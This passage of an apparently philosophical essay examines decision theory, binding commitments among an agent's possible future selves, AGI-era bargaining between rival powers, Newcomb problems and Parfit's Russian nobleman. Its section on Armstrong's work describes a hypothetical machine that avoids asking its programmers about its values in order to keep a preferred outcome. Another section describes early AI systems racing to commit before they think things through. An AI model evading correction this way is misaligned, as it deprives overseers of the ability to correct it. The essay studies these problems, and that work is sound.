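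An agent that compares every possible policy before it learns its values will consider "learn your values and act on them" among them. The policy it chooses therefore cannot look worse to it, at that stage, than that one. Deciding early can hurt the agent only if there was something it could not write into the policy, because it didn't think of it or because working out the details was too hard.

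### What two rivals lose by waiting

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates in detail what would be lost by waiting. It considers deals that people may have to make before an *intelligence explosion*, a period of very rapid AI progress, because the deals depend on nobody yet knowing the outcome. In its main example, the United States and China each have some chance of winning a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to take almost all future resources.

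The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would be left with 1. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. If the United States has a probability *p* of winning, its expected utility without a deal is

*p* × log 10,000 + (1 − *p*) × log 1 = 4*p*,

and China's is 4(1 − *p*). At even odds each side expects a utility of 2, which is also the utility of having 100 units for certain. An even split would give each of them 5,000.

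A gamble's *certainty equivalent* is the guaranteed amount that someone would accept in place of it. For the United States this is 10^(4*p*) units, and for China it is 10^(4(1 − *p*)). Both sides can gain from a deal if these two amounts add up to less than the 10,000 units. Forethought calls the difference the surplus.

| Probability that the US wins | US would accept | China would accept | Surplus | Would both accept an even split? |
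|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | No |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | No |

The logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.70. The United States will accept an even split if 4*p* is at most 3.70, so *p* can be at most about 0.92. China will accept it if 4(1 − *p*) is at most 3.70, so *p* must be at least about 0.08. Outside this range, some deal still benefits both sides, but the side that is ahead needs more than half.

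Waiting tends to reduce the surplus even if the odds are already uneven. Suppose the United States has a 0.8 chance, and next year's news will move it to either 0.99 or 0.61 with equal probability. The average is still 0.8, as it must be if both sides use their present information properly. The surplus would be about 9,688 at 0.61 and 879 at 0.99, for an average of about 5,280, compared with 8,409 today. The average falls because the surplus is a *concave* function of the odds, meaning its graph bends downwards, so the surplus lost if the odds move to 0.99 is greater than the surplus gained if they move to 0.61.

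Skyrms derives Good's theorem from the same fact about averages, but the curve bends the other way: the expected utility of the best available act is a convex function of the agent's beliefs. Learning spreads those beliefs out, which helps on average. Learning can therefore help each party choose better alone, even when it destroys what they could have gained together.

The side that is ahead may still prefer to wait, because its certainty equivalent rises on average as news arrives, which improves its bargaining position in later talks. Forethought answers that the weaker side can offer it better terms now, using the surplus that waiting would destroy.

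The gain from a split depends heavily on the utility function. If each side's utility were the square root of its resources, as in the farmers' example, the gamble at even odds would be worth about 2,550 units for certain. If each additional unit added the same utility, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, and neither side would gain from a split.

### What carries over to possible selves

Unlike the possible future selves of a single agent, the two powers both exist, know what they want and can negotiate. But the same arithmetic can be applied to an agent with 10,000 units of effort and an even chance of coming to want paperclips or lollipops. Suppose both items are equally easy to make in either world, and each self's value grows with the logarithm of the number made of the item it wants. Under self-service, the self that arrives spends all the effort on its own item, and the other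 gets only 1 unit's worth. Each self then faces the same gamble as the two powers, an even chance of 10,000 units' worth or 1, which is as good to it as a certain 100. If whichever self arrives divides the effort equally, each is certain of 5,000.

Here the selves gain because a little of something is worth far more than none, whereas the gains in the original coin example came only from each world being better suited to one of the two items. A compromise between Demski's puppy and rainbow hypotheses would also produce gains if each extra puppy or rainbow were worth less than the one before.

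As before, there is no gain if the selves' values are branch-bound. The paperclip self then cares only about the branch where it exists, and the choice there is between 10,000 paperclips and 5,000.

In some ways the argument fits an agent's possible future selves better than it fits rival powers. It requires the parties to agree about the odds, and an agent with a single set of beliefs about its future values gives its possible selves a shared estimate of those odds. The self that is most likely to exist also can't hold out for better terms, because it doesn't exist yet. Another part of the essay applies even to an agent whose possible selves have nothing to trade.

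Suppose Ava and Ben each have 50 units. Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain moral theory is right, in which case each unit would do 100 times as much good. Ben doesn't care whether the theory is right. He agrees to give Ava his 50 units if it turns out to be right, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ava's expected moral impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4. Ava doesn't need to care about possibilities that turn out not to be real to want this deal, and an agent that is unsure of its own values could make a similar one with outsiders. But it has to do so before the answer is known, because Ben won't give up his units for nothing once he learns that the theory is right.

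### Small commitments and who enforces them

Forethought takes the danger of rash deals seriously. In the 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and many people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums. The essay distinguishes such mistakes from ordinary regret, like wishing you hadn't made a fair bet that you lost, because giving something away without understanding what it is is a bad decision whatever happens later.

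It suggests several safeguards. People could be required to pass a test showing that they understand a deal before they sign it. A trusted adjudicator could cancel deals that were unwise given what the parties could have known at the time. A deal could cover only a fixed period, as when the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years. The law could cap the share of future resources that anyone may commit, perhaps at 10 per cent.

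Capping how much the winner hands over loses less of a deal's benefit than one might expect. With logarithmic utility, an even gamble is worth the square root of the product of its two outcomes. If the winner hands over a tenth of the 10,000 units, each side has an even chance of 9,000 or 1,000, which is worth √(9,000 × 1,000) = 3,000. That is thirty times the gamble's value without a deal (100) and three-fifths of the value of an even split (5,000). Even handing over one per cent raises the gamble's value from 100 to about 995. For selves whose returns diminish this quickly, the fourth claim is therefore easiest to defend for small commitments, which leave most of the agent's resources free for whatever it learns.

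A right to cancel is harder to adapt to an agent. Two powers can appoint an outsider to judge whether their deal was a mistake. If the agent leaves that judgment to its later self, the judge will already want paperclips and will gain by finding fault with the deal. The agent would have to name another judge in advance or specify what would count as a mistake.

Enforcement is also a problem for the two powers, since a side that becomes confident of winning has a strong reason to break the agreement and no court has authority over it. Forethought considers having both powers grow at the same rate, with each able to punish small violations by the other. This would work only if each could see what the other was doing and no single violation could be decisive. Other proposals are AI systems that bind their own side to the agreement and a jointly built force that polices it. Forethought is unsure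 whether these would work, but is more hopeful than not.

Possible selves cannot punish each other. If the paperclip self in L keeps all its effort for paperclips, the lollipop self will never exist to retaliate. The agent would have to bind itself beforehand or rely on a third party.

### Possibilities the agent has not thought of

An agent can gain by committing even under considerable ordinary uncertainty. Suppose that in the original coin example, "trade" fails completely with probability *q*, because the unwanted item, which the agent expected to make easily, can't be made in either world. Each self expects 5(1 − *q*) from "trade" and 0.5 from self-service, so "trade" is better whenever *q* is below 0.9. The agent could do even better by adding a clause for that failure.

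An agent cannot add a clause to its policy for a possibility it has never thought of. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an agent should do if, after committing to a policy, it thinks of a possibility that would have led it to choose a different one. They call thinking of a new possibility *awareness growth*, and distinguish it from learning which of several known possibilities is true.

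Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent moves first, but can predict her policy perfectly. Alice gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to keep going whatever happens, a normal opponent foresees this and swerves. If her policy is to swerve when the opponent keeps going, the opponent keeps going and she gets −1.

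Suppose there is a probability *c* that the opponent is crazy and will keep going whatever Alice does. Never swerving is then worth −10*c* to Alice, and swerving when the opponent keeps going is worth −1. She should be willing to swerve if *c* is above one-tenth.

Suppose, however, that Alice had not thought of crazy opponents when she committed to never swerving. The possibility occurs to her only when she sees her opponent keep going. A *closed-minded* updateless agent sticks to its plan. An *open-minded* one works out what probability it should have given crazy opponents at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability, as far as its earlier acts still allow. If Alice is open-minded and decides that *c* should have been one-half, she swerves.

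Open-mindedness changes Alice's starting probabilities to include what she had overlooked, but it doesn't allow her to abandon a policy merely because she has turned out to be in the branch where it does badly. If she decides that *c* should have been one-twentieth, she keeps going, even though a normal opponent would have foreseen that and swerved, so the opponent she faces must be crazy and they will crash.

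An opponent can also exploit it. If Alice would give crazy opponents a probability above one-tenth, a normal opponent can keep going just to make her think of them. She then swerves and gets −1, while a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always both follow the policy that is best by the revised starting point and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer to follow the best policy and risk exploitation.

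They leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values. Their distinction at least separates two cases in the coin example that a self that wants to renege might try to confuse. The paperclip self in L cannot reopen the bargain by saying it has discovered that it wants paperclips, since the agent had already given that possibility a probability of one-half. But if the agent finds that it wants music, which was never on its list, it can ask what bargain it would have made had music been included.

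It then needs a probability for music. One proposal that Macé and colleagues discuss, called *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. If music gets one-fifth, paperclips and lollipops get two-fifths each. The proposal doesn't determine how much music should get, and some philosophers argue that a new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones. An agent that already wants music would be tempted to choose a high figure. It would be safer to settle the principles for assigning such probabilities before the change, an approach that Macé and colleagues find attractive for beliefs.

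### Learning and bargaining power

Commitments are most likely to be ill-informed when other agents are watching. In ordinary Chicken, the first driver seen throwing away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit before learning much about the other. If both commit, they crash. Macé and colleagues worry that early AI systems might enter a *commitment race* and bind themselves before they have thought of all the relevant possibilities.

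Information can help an agent choose well, but acting on it can also give others a strategic advantage. A driver who waits to see what the other does can avoid a crash, but once the other driver knows this, she can keep going and count on him to swerve. The same can happen when he reasons about her instead of watching her. If he concludes that she is probably stubborn and swerves for that reason, she benefits from being stubborn.

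An updateless agent can safely learn whatever it likes, provided that it responds to each piece of news as it would have wanted to from its original standpoint. If the best policy is to keep going regardless, seeing the other driver keep going won't change what the agent does.

This answers the worry about ignorance, but the agent must still decide in advance which news should affect which acts, using the beliefs it has at the start. If it waits to see the news before deciding whether to use it, its decision already depends on the news, and an opponent can exploit that. No rule settles this for every set of starting beliefs. For example, two drivers who each start out confident that the other will swerve may both commit to never swerving.

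An agent that is only arranging a bargain among its own possible selves does not need to hurry. It chooses one policy for all of them, so the paperclip self can't get better terms by committing before the lollipop self. The agent can take time to look for missing candidates and improve its options, as long as it does not find out which self it will be. In the coin example, it can safely investigate very little, because learning which item is easier to make would let it infer what it will want.

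## Would the agent rewrite itself to keep the bargain?

An agent that has chosen one policy for all its possible selves still has to make sure that whichever self it becomes follows that policy. The fifth claim is that an agent able to rewrite itself would ensure this in advance. Whether the claim holds depends on what the agent wants when it rewrites itself and on what the rewrite can still affect.

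### Stability, consistency and stubbornness

Let *R* be the agent's present way of deciding, including both its values and its rule for choosing acts. Let *V*(*R′*) be the utility that the agent expects, by its present values and beliefs, if it switches to *R′* from now on. The agent is *reflectively stable* if

*V*(*R*) ≥ *V*(*R′*)

for every *R′* it could switch to. In other words, it would not replace its own way of deciding even if it could. The cost of switching counts against *R′*, so an agent may be stable only because rewriting is expensive.

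In the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's version of dynamic consistency, if it would be rational to choose a whole plan outright, it is also rational to carry out each step when the time comes. An agent that violates this principle usually has a motive to rewrite itself, since it expects to abandon a plan it prefers. But a dynamically consistent agent can still be unstable, in the sense that it would choose to change its own decision rule. Suppose a billionaire will pay $1 million to anyone who stops maximising expected utility by tomorrow. An expected utility maximiser with no other decisions ahead of her has no plan to abandon, but she would change her rule to get the money.

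An agent can be reflectively stable without being stubborn about its values. Suppose someone offers a paperclip maker 1,000 paperclips if it will spend a week wanting lollipops. A stubborn agent refuses because it won't let anything alter its values. An agent that judges the offer by the number of paperclips accepts if it would otherwise have made fewer than 1,000 that week. A reflectively stable agent can also change its goals as it learns. Demski's machine, for example, can switch from puppies to rainbows when it learns what people value, and if people's values are branch-bound, it has no reason to prevent the switch.

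### Christiano's argument

Christiano begins with a creature whose goals change every midnight. On Monday it wants to create art, and on Tuesday it wants to create joy. It is reflectively unstable, because on Monday it would stop the change if it could. Yet it isn't making a mistake when it pursues joy on Tuesday, and it has no special reason to go back to Monday's projects.

He thinks people are like this too. Suppose that at 7 a.m. he believes a bell is as likely as not to ring at 8. If either the Paul who hears it or the Paul who doesn't must stub a toe, he doesn't mind which. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much rather it were the Paul who didn't. This might only mean that he cared about the real Paul all along and has now learned which one that is. To address this, he imagines a machine that copies him at 7 and sends the copies to two cities, only one of which has a bell. Both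 Pauls are now real, yet the one who hears the bell still comes to favour himself. Before the copying he knew there would be two Pauls and cared about both, which counts against the reply that he had simply been unsure which copy he was.

Christiano concludes that how much someone cares about other versions of himself is a matter of preference, and that rational minds can differ on it. If an observation narrows that concern, the earlier and later selves want different things, as the creature does on Monday and Tuesday. The conflict comes from the change in values, not from the rule for choosing acts. But an agent that could modify itself before the observation would still gain by committing to a compromise among its later versions.

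He gives a simple case in the discussion beneath his post. If an agent's preferences are about to become either A or B at random, it is worth giving something up to make them a suitably weighted mixture of the two instead. An agent that likes paperclips and lollipops equally before the toss would give up as many as 9 points for this, because it would lose that much if it kept only one of its tastes. The weights don't need to be exact, because a wide range of them leads to the trade.

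An agent that cared about neither item before the toss would give up nothing to get the mixture. The fifth claim therefore doesn't follow from the first, because an agent can be unsure what it will value and still have no reason to care about the bargain now.

### The transparent Newcomb problem

Christiano applies the argument to a game with two transparent boxes, in which the player may take one box or both. The small box contains $1,000. The big box contains $10,000 if a very accurate predictor expected her to leave the small box no matter what she saw in the big one. Otherwise the big box is empty.

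Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. A player who always leaves the small box expects 0.99 × $10,000 = $9,900. One who always takes it expects 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $11,000 = $1,100.

| | Leaves the small box | Takes the small box |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, before she looks | $9,900 | $1,100 |
| She sees an empty big box | $0 | $1,000 |
| She sees a full big box | $10,000 | $11,000 |

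Before looking, she would pay up to $8,800 for a reliable way to stop herself from taking the small box. Once she has looked, she gets $1,000 more by taking it, whatever she has seen. Leaving the small box is the better policy beforehand if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain why treating one's own act as evidence doesn't help here. Leaving the small box is evidence that the big one is full, but once the player has seen inside the big box, her act gives her no further evidence about its contents. *Functional decision theory*, a close relative of UDT, recommends leaving the small box because it evaluates the player's rule without accounting for what she has observed.

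In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the predictor fills the big box if it expects that the player would leave the small box on seeing the big one full. The player can then do best by leaving the small box only when the big one is full. Christiano's version is harsher, because the player must also be willing to leave the $1,000 in the small box when the big one is empty.

On his reading, seeing the empty box narrows the player's concern, as hearing the bell narrowed Paul's.

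He also considers a predictor that works by imagining her in detail. If she sees an empty box, she might be the imagined player, whose choice determines what a real person receives. She should still take the money if she cares only about her own experiences, but if she wants it for charity, she may prefer to leave it so that the real person finds $10,000. One reader pointed out that she would also need a view about why someone was imagining her, since another predictor might reward people who take both boxes.

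### Bargains that start with the rewrite

Suppose the player first hears about such games on Wednesday and can rewrite herself at once. If the predictor examined her on Tuesday and has already filled the box or left it empty, no rewrite can change its contents, so a new self that left the small box would lose $1,000. If the predictor will examine her on Thursday, the rewrite raises her expected winnings from $1,100 to $9,900. So if she judges rewrites by their effects, she will create a self that leaves the small box when the prediction comes from an examination after Wednesday, and takes it otherwise.

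A comment on the essay *Can you control the past* describes two agents who adopt a new decision theory but still take both boxes if the prediction came before they adopted it, even if the predictor could foresee that they would adopt it. The commenter thinks this is hardly sane behaviour, and concludes that an agent that considers only the effects of its acts cannot fully repair itself.

An evidential reasoner has a different cut-off. Her decision to rewrite herself on Wednesday is evidence of what a good predictor foresaw on Tuesday, so she has reason to make her new policy cover Tuesday's prediction too, provided she hasn't seen what is in the boxes. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* notes that she must understand the situation and have a chance to commit herself before she learns their contents.

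What the agent wants now also limits which bargains it will honour. If the coin's agent can rewrite itself only after landing in L, it already wants only paperclips and has no reason to rewrite itself to keep the bargain. It also wouldn't restore a taste for marbles that it lost last year, though last year's self might have wanted marbles included. Christiano likewise sees no particular reason to restore the values one had before earlier changes. A bargain from before the agent existed would need some other justification.

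*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats the exception for old predictions as unimportant in practice, because nobody has predicted people's earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter.

### Cooperation without a rewrite

One reader replied to Christiano that an agent may not need to freeze its values to benefit all of its selves. If its future selves are similar enough and treat their own choices as evidence of what the others will choose, each can cooperate and expect the others to do the same.

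This could solve the prisoner's dilemma between branches, where a self with cross-branch values gets 10 if both trade, 1 if neither does, 11 if only the other trades and 0 if only it does. Let *r* be the probability that the other self makes the same choice. The paperclip self then expects 10*r* from trading and

*r* + 11(1 − *r*) = 11 − 10*r*

from serving itself. Trading is better when *r* is above 0.55. This is the same threshold as in the transparent Newcomb problem, because Christiano's dollar amounts are these payoffs multiplied by 1,000.

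The solution depends on the selves' values. If the paperclip self has actual-world values and knows that it is in L, it does better by serving itself even if *r* is 1. Another comment raised a similar difficulty about the midnight creature, which gains nothing by repaying the favour on Tuesday once it knows how much it did for itself on Monday. Christiano agreed that this kind of cooperation works only for updateless agents, or for agents unsure whether they exist only in someone's imagination. Two copies in different cities can cooperate more easily, since both are real and neither has to know what the other has done. If the coin's selves have actual-world values, the agent can rewrite itself before the toss to secure gains that correlation cannot.

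The bargain may also fail because the two selves don't reason similarly enough. The discussion under Wei Dai's post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* distinguishes cooperation based on symmetry from cooperation based on reading each other's source code. One participant expects symmetry to be fragile, because a small difference in code or circumstances could break it. Dai hopes that agents with somewhat different code would still be correlated closely enough. The paperclip and lollipop selves are mirror images, so there is unusually good reason to expect them to choose alike. Someone's childless self and parent self may not reason so similarly. If *r* falls to one-half, trading is worth 5, while self-service is worth 6.

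In the same discussion, a commenter imagines an agent that has just woken up and finds its utility function in a sealed envelope. It can open the envelope right away or first commit to cooperating with every other agent that faces this choice. Before they open their envelopes, these agents are as alike as they will ever be. They also really exist and can help one another, so an agent that wants only to satisfy the utility function in its envelope, whatever it is, has a reason to commit. For instance, the commitment would stop it from later killing a sleeping agent to steal five dollars.

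Dai gives a case in which an agent would not want to become more cooperative. Suppose two agents cooperate with anyone likely enough to share their way of reasoning, a third always defects, and nobody can tell them apart. They are paired at random for a single prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, each cooperator expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 when it plays, and would expect only 1 if the cooperators switched to defecting. The defector always meets a cooperator, so it gets 11, and would get only 10 if it became a cooperator. So whether an agent has reason to change its way of deciding can depend on which other agents it might face, and Dai thinks this removes a major argument for UDT.

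### Which selves the rewrite favours

Christiano describes keeping one's present values as a way of carrying out trades that benefit all of one's possible versions. The transparent Newcomb problem doesn't fit this description well, because the policy of leaving the small box makes each possible self $1,000 worse off in the situation it sees. A self that sees an empty box gets $0 instead of $1,000, and one that sees a full box gets $10,000 instead of $11,000. The policy raises the expected amount only because it raises the chance of a full box from 1 to 99 per cent.

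One of Christiano's readers noticed that leaving the small box makes selves who see a full box more likely to exist but doesn't improve their prospects. The policy isn't a bargain that benefits those selves unless they value having come to exist. In the coin example, by contrast, "trade" doesn't change the odds of the toss.

The reader who suggested correlated decisions thought that two other effects of fixing one's values would outweigh the mutual gains. Fixing one's values changes which selves are likely to exist, and it transfers benefits from selves who are well placed to give help to selves who are well placed to receive it. Suppose that in P, one unit of effort makes 1 paperclip or 2 lollipops, while L is unchanged. If each self serves only its own values, the two worlds together produce 1 paperclip and 2 lollipops. An agent that keeps valuing both equally would make lollipops in both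 worlds, which raises the total from 3 to 12 but deprives the paperclip self of its one paperclip. The reader still considered such transfers worthwhile overall.

Someone else objected that if later selves are separate agents, fixing their values looks like brainwashing them into agreement. Christiano accepted that a creature with changing values should generally respect its predecessors and successors much as it respects other agents. But he thought the case for preventing a change was unusually clear when the present values are already a fair compromise among the later ones. An agent that likes both paperclips and lollipops meets that condition, but the midnight creature on Monday does not, because it would impose art on a successor that wants to create joy.

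### Steering what one will learn

An agent that can influence its own values might use that power to avoid learning what they are. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes a machine that assigns a probability of one-half each to two possibilities, that it should bake cakes or that it should kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can also ask its programmers which is right.

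If the machine doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, with an expected value of ½ × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will make one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. By the values it will have after hearing the answer, asking is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so it should ask. But a badly designed machine might judge those future acts by its present values, which are split evenly between cake and death. A cake then counts as 0.5 and three deaths as 1.5, for an average of 1. This is less than the 1.5 it expects from not asking, so it prefers not to ask.

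Correcting this error isn't enough. Suppose the machine judges future acts by its future values, but can already predict that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is then worth 1 and staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so the machine would avoid asking. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask. Armstrong proposes a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics", which resembles London and Mohseni's assumption about present and future valuations. The machine must not expect any of its actions to raise or lower, on average, the probability of any set of values. A machine that knows the answer will be "cake" must therefore already be certain that making cake is right.

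Even this condition is not enough. Suppose the machine can make three of one item but only one of the other, and will find out which before acting. Without further guidance, it makes three of the easy item, for an expected value of 1.5. Now suppose it expects a reliable source to announce that the hard item is the right one. Hearing this would leave it with a value of 1, so it would rather not listen, even though the average probability of each answer stays at one-half. The condition therefore has to hold given any fact the machine might learn, such as "cakes are easy". Armstrong isn't sure how to build such an agent.

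His alternative is to compensate the agent for a change of values. When it switches from utility function *u* to *v*, its score becomes

*v* − E(*v* | change) + E(*u* | no change),

apart from a constant. Before the switch, the first two terms cancel out on average. The agent therefore expects the same score as if it had kept *u*, and has no motive to block or encourage the change.

Suppose someone built the agent in the coin example this way, with an initial liking for both items. It would expect 10 points whether or not the toss removed one of its tastes, so it would give up nothing to prevent the removal. The self that arrived in L would then make one paperclip. The fifth claim is false of this agent, even though its original values favour the trade. The drawback of this design, Armstrong notes, is that the agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

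### Caring about the copy one is

*Indexical* values refer to the agent's own position, as the words "I", "here" and "now" do. The Paul who hears the bell and wants the other copy to stub his toe has indexical values. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* treats puzzles about copies as variants of one problem that differ in how altruistic the copies are towards one another.

Dai argues that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. Before Paul is copied, he would arrange for either copy to give up $1 whenever this would give the other $2. Afterwards, a selfish copy would refuse. UDT avoids the conflict by assigning utility to whole worlds, whose descriptions don't mark any person as "me". But people do seem to care specially about themselves, and Dai considers it an open problem what they should do about this.

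Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, replied that committing to care about one's copies is always sensible, so failing to care about them is irrational. She compares it to impatience that makes someone's choices conflict over time. She says both traits may describe human psychology accurately, but rational agents should be able to settle such conflicts by internal negotiation and become fully coherent.

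Her own model of negotiation gives a more qualified result. In it, agents start by demanding the best outcome they could hope for, then gradually lower their demands until some group can guarantee what its members ask. Agents that are similar enough reach an efficient outcome in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, but very different ones may both defect. She withdrew an earlier, more general claim about efficiency during the exchange. The copies in two cities could at least negotiate, but a self in L cannot hear an offer from P, so the agent would have to work out both sides' demands by itself, preferably before the toss.

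Values that don't mention the agent can also be unstable, as another commenter suggested. An agent that values "more paperclips in the real world" favours the trade before the toss but rejects it in L. "The real world" is arguably indexical, since it refers to whichever world the speaker is in. If so, Dai's problem also applies to values about the actual world.

### What the wish to bind a later self proves

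Kosoy concludes that because a commitment would be sensible, a self that doesn't act on it is irrational. DiGiovanni rejects this inference in *Against dynamic consistency*. He follows the philosopher Brian Hedden in treating a person at different times as different decision-makers. If the earlier one can bind the later one to leave the small box, she should. But if she only intends it, the later one is free to choose and does better by taking the $1,000. The earlier one's intention doesn't oblige the later one, just as one person's support for a social norm doesn't oblige everyone else.

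Carlsmith has asked why a traveller in the desert shouldn't just pay the driver, if he would be willing to rig a bomb to blow off his own arm should he fail to pay. DiGiovanni answers with a story in which the traveller's mother, who values his life as much as he does, meets them in the city, and the frail, harmless driver demands that she burn $5. Her son is already safe, so burning the money would achieve nothing. DiGiovanni thinks the traveller at the cash machine is in the same position.

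Defenders of functional decision theory use a different test. As Schwarz describes their view, a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent, and people who leave the small box generally end up richer. This test covers all the situations the player might face, but a player in front of an empty box is in only one of them. Greene observes in *Rationality and Success* (2013) that standard decision theory requires agents to privilege the perspective of the moment of decision. The two sides can therefore agree on every payoff in the Newcomb table and still disagree about which row to use when judging what is rational.

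In the interview *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Christiano calls this disagreement largely semantic. He says most people who recommend taking both boxes would agree that they should stop doing what they call the right thing if they could. He also doubts that any of them, if pressed, would defend building an AI system that decides the way they do. Someone designing a machine, or an agent choosing its successor, can use the figures from before the boxes are open without settling what "rational" means.

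However, each self can wish to bind the other. On Monday, the midnight creature would like to make its Tuesday self produce art, and on Tuesday it wishes it could have made its Monday self prepare for creating joy. Only the earlier self can act on its wish, because actions can't change the past, but that advantage doesn't show that the later self is mistaken.

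## Is a self that breaks the bargain incoherent?

The sixth claim, that the later self should keep the bargain, is easiest to test in cases where an earlier self actually made one. Parfit (1973) gives the best-known example in *Later selves and moral principles*.

A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he no longer exists. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

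Someone who has received a promise can usually release the person who made it. Parfit allows an exception when something clouds the recipient's judgement, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend never to give him. But the landowner is thinking clearly. His wife can believe he is unable to release her only if she thinks he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

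Parfit thinks she could reasonably see it that way if a person's identity over time consists in connections of memory, intention and character, of varying strength. She may regard the landowner as only a later self of the young man she married, and her promise as like one made to a friend who has since died.

The same view weakens the young man's power to bind the landowner. Parfit notes that a promise to help someone and all her later selves seems straightforward, but if you make a promise on behalf of all your own later selves, someone could object that people can bind only themselves. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this objection against the example, arguing that if one self cannot commit another, the young man had no right to sign away land that only the landowner would inherit. The wife will have changed too, and if she is now a new self, she never made the promise.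 Beck adds that the landowner keeps some of the young man's memories and projects, so he may also keep some of the young man's right to release her from the promise.

Parfit's paper contains a possible answer. It may make sense to think that children inherit their parents' commitments, and if so, later selves could inherit commitments from earlier ones. But Parfit says that most people think their own commitments do not bind their children. The bargaining picture has the same difficulty because its parties are separate possible selves, and the more separate they are, the less obvious it is that an earlier self can make commitments for them.

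The landowner can also complain that he loses his land under the document and gets nothing in return. The paperclip and lollipop selves have no such complaint, because "trade" improved both their prospects.

### What coherence requires

The landowner's present wishes don't conflict. He wants the land, believes his wife can save it for him, and asks her to. An agent is *coherent at a time* if a single utility function and a single set of probabilities can represent everything it prefers at that time, and by this standard he is coherent.

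Coherence *over time* rules out dynamic inconsistency, unless the agent has learned something that its plan didn't allow for. The landowner fails this requirement because his younger self foresaw the change and planned for it.

A policy, meaning the agent's complete list of acts, is coherent if some fixed set of weights on the agent's candidate values makes it the best one available. Suppose the wife gives in. The landowner has then paid a lawyer to give the land away and paid again to keep it. The young man would rather have given the land to the peasants and the landowner would rather have kept it, but both would rather have saved the fees. So no weighting of their wishes makes signing the document and then revoking it the best policy. Never signing and keeping the land would have been coherent, because that policy is best when the landowner's wishes have enough weight.

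### Paying for the trade and paying to escape it

The coin example makes it possible to calculate the size of this kind of loss. Suppose the agent has actual-world values and, before the toss, gives each of its two candidate values a weight of one-half. "Trade" is then worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 5, and self-service is worth ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5. The agent would pay up to 4.5 for the trade. (For an agent that counted every paperclip and lollipop as a full point, the gain was 9.)

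Suppose the agent's machine makes whatever the agent comes to want, unless a broker adjusts it. The agent also has some tokens, each worth one point to it before the toss and to either self afterwards. Before the toss, the broker offers to adjust the machine for "trade" at a price of 4 tokens, and the agent accepts. The coin puts the agent in L, where it wants paperclips but the machine is about to make 10 lollipops. The broker now offers to undo the adjustment for 0.9 tokens. Undoing it would give the paperclip self one paperclip, so that self would pay up to 1 token.

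The machine then makes one paperclip, as it would have if the agent had never met the broker, and the agent has 4.9 fewer tokens. The same thing happens in P, with a lollipop instead of a paperclip. Philosophers call a series of deals like this a *money pump*. The broker doesn't need to know how the coin will land, and the agent ends up worse off by both its earlier values and its new ones.

It's hard to say which self went wrong, even though this looks like strong evidence of incoherence. By the time the paperclip self hears the second offer, it has already lost the first fee, and buying a paperclip for 0.9 leaves it better off. The earlier agent would also have been right to pay if the adjustment had lasted. Its mistake was not considering what its later self would do.

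### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Economists have long studied people whose preferences shift predictably. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains that Robert Strotz considered people who value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. He showed in 1955 that when the reduction depends only on the length of the wait, such people will stick to their plans in every situation only if each extra day reduces the value by the same proportion.

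Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to agents whose attitude to waiting changes as they age. These agents never revise their plans in any situation if and only if their later weights on the remaining dates are a constant multiple of their earlier ones. If the ratio between two weights changes, there is a choice that the agent will plan to make one way and later make another way.

The same reasoning applies to weights on goods. The agent in the coin example starts with equal weights on paperclips and lollipops and ends with all its weight on one of them, so the broker can sell it both deals.

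In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent collects rewards over three periods, which can be thought of as days. On day 1 it multiplies the rewards on the three days by 2, 1 and 2. On day 2 it will multiply those on the remaining two days by 3 and 1. It can take a reward of 4 immediately and nothing afterwards, which is worth 2 × 4 = 8. Or it can take 1 on day 1 and choose on day 2 between two ways of continuing:

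- It can take 3 on day 2 and nothing on day 3. On day 1 this route is worth 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5.
- It can take 1 on day 2 and 3 on day 3. On day 1 this route is worth 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9.

On day 1 the agent prefers the patient route. By day 2, taking 3 at once is worth 3 × 3 = 9 and waiting is worth 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6, so the agent will want to take the 3.

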